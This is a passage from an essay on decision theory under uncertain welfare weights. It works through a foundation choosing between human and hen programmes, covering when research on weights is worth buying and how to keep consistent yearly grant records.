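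The foundation can predict this. It expects 60 units without the study and 50 with it, so it would refuse the study, and would give up almost 10 units to avoid seeing the result. It could instead resolve to ignore the result, but following the rule would require it to break that resolution once the result arrived. Maximality would permit either programme after the study. A foundation that compared whole plans by maximality could accept the study, because it would already have excluded the plan of funding the established programme whatever the result.

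Research that narrows the range of hen weights doesn't cause this problem if the unit of account stays the same, because an option's lowest total over part of the range can't be lower than its lowest total over the whole range. Changing units between decisions can cause it. In hen units, Gamma-maximin would move the foundation from 110 human units to the hens, because the lowest totals are 220 for the human units and 1,000 for the hens. In human units, it would then move the foundation from the hens, whose lowest total is 20, to 100 human units, which is 10 fewer than it started with.

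### When research on weights is worth buying

Research on hens' welfare weight can settle the running case only if it places the whole range above or below the crossover weight of 0.1.

| Finding about the hen weight | New range | Programmes that maximality permits |
|---|---|---|
| It is at least 0.12 | 0.12 to 0.5 | Hen |
| It is at most 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.08 | Human |
| It is at least 0.09 | 0.09 to 0.5 | Human and hen |
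| It is at most 0.3 | 0.02 to 0.3 | All three |
| It is between 0.05 and 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.2 | All three |

Before paying for a study, the foundation should ask whether any likely result would appear in the first two rows. More evidence that hens can handle complex choices probably wouldn't if the acuity problem is a sound objection. Research can also widen the range by showing that an earlier bound had less support than people thought.

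Suppose a study costs 10% of the budget and would reveal the exact hen weight. The foundation would then put the remaining 90% into the better programme, which yields 90 human units if the weight is 0.02 and the equivalent of 450 if it is 0.5. Without the study, the foundation could have put the whole budget into that programme, yielding 100 or 500. The study therefore isn't the best choice at any single weight, so E-admissibility, applied to single weights, would exclude it and, for the same reason, all other paid research on weights.

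Judging the study at a single weight is a mistake, because someone who knew the weight wouldn't need a study. Single weights were enough for comparing programmes because each programme's total is linear in the hen weight. The total for studying first and then choosing changes slope at 0.1, so the foundation also has to consider probability distributions over the weights. If 0.02 and 0.5 are equally likely, buying the study has an expected total of 270 human units, compared with 260 for the hen programme and 100 for the human programme. In hen units, the expected totals are 2,700 for buying the study, 2,600 for the human programme and 1,000 for the hen programme. With these probabilities, the study is worth buying in either unit if it costs less than about 13% of the budget.

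At other probabilities, the most the foundation should pay depends on the unit it uses. If there is an 80% chance that the weight is 0.02, it should pay up to 36% of its budget when it counts in human units, but only up to 4% when it counts in hen units.

### A procedure for a yearly budget

At the start of the year, the foundation can list the grants it expects to consider and compare combinations of them. Suppose it can fund either people or hens this year and again next year. The human programme yields 100 human units in either year, while the hen programme yields 1,000 hen units this year and 950 next year. Funding people first and hens second produces 100 human units and 950 hen units. The opposite order produces 100 human units and 1,000 hen units, so it is better at every hen weight. A foundation that looked at one year at a time could easily miss this, because each choice in the worse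 order is permissible on its own.

The foundation can't foresee every opportunity, so it also needs a record of past choices. For each decision, it should note the options, their yields, the range of weights, the unit of account, and the weights at which the chosen option was best. Before making a new grant, it can check whether the grant and its past choices would together be worse at every weight than some other combination of the recorded options.

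Williams's score is stricter, because it requires a single hen weight at which every choice was best. Suppose the foundation has chosen 100 human units over 1,000 hen units, and now has a small grant that could yield either 12 human units or 100 hen units. The first choice was best only if the hen weight is at most 0.1, and choosing hens now would be best only if it is at least 0.12, so the score requires the foundation to help people again. The looser check permits either option, since choosing hens now would bring the total to 100 human units and 100 hen units, and no other combination of the two choices beats that at every weight. But if the foundation could have divided the first grant, it could have given a tenth of it to hens and used the small grant for people, which would have produced two more human units and just as many hen units. The stricter check is therefore better for money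 that the foundation can divide, and the looser one for grants that are all or nothing.

New evidence can justify a switch that the record would otherwise rule out. If the foundation funds people this year and then learns that the hen weight is at least 0.12, it should switch to hens and start a new record. Elga's argument doesn't show that this is a mistake, because it applies only to people whose opinions stay the same.

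But the foundation could abuse this freedom. If it raised its lowest hen weight to 0.12 whenever it wanted to fund hens, and cut its highest to 0.08 whenever it wanted to fund people, it could trade 110 human units for the hen programme and then trade that for 100 human units, all while appearing to follow its rules. It should write down the reason for any new bound before working out which programme the change would favour. A new study or an error in an old one would be a good reason, as long as the foundation would have accepted the same reason for a change in the other direction.
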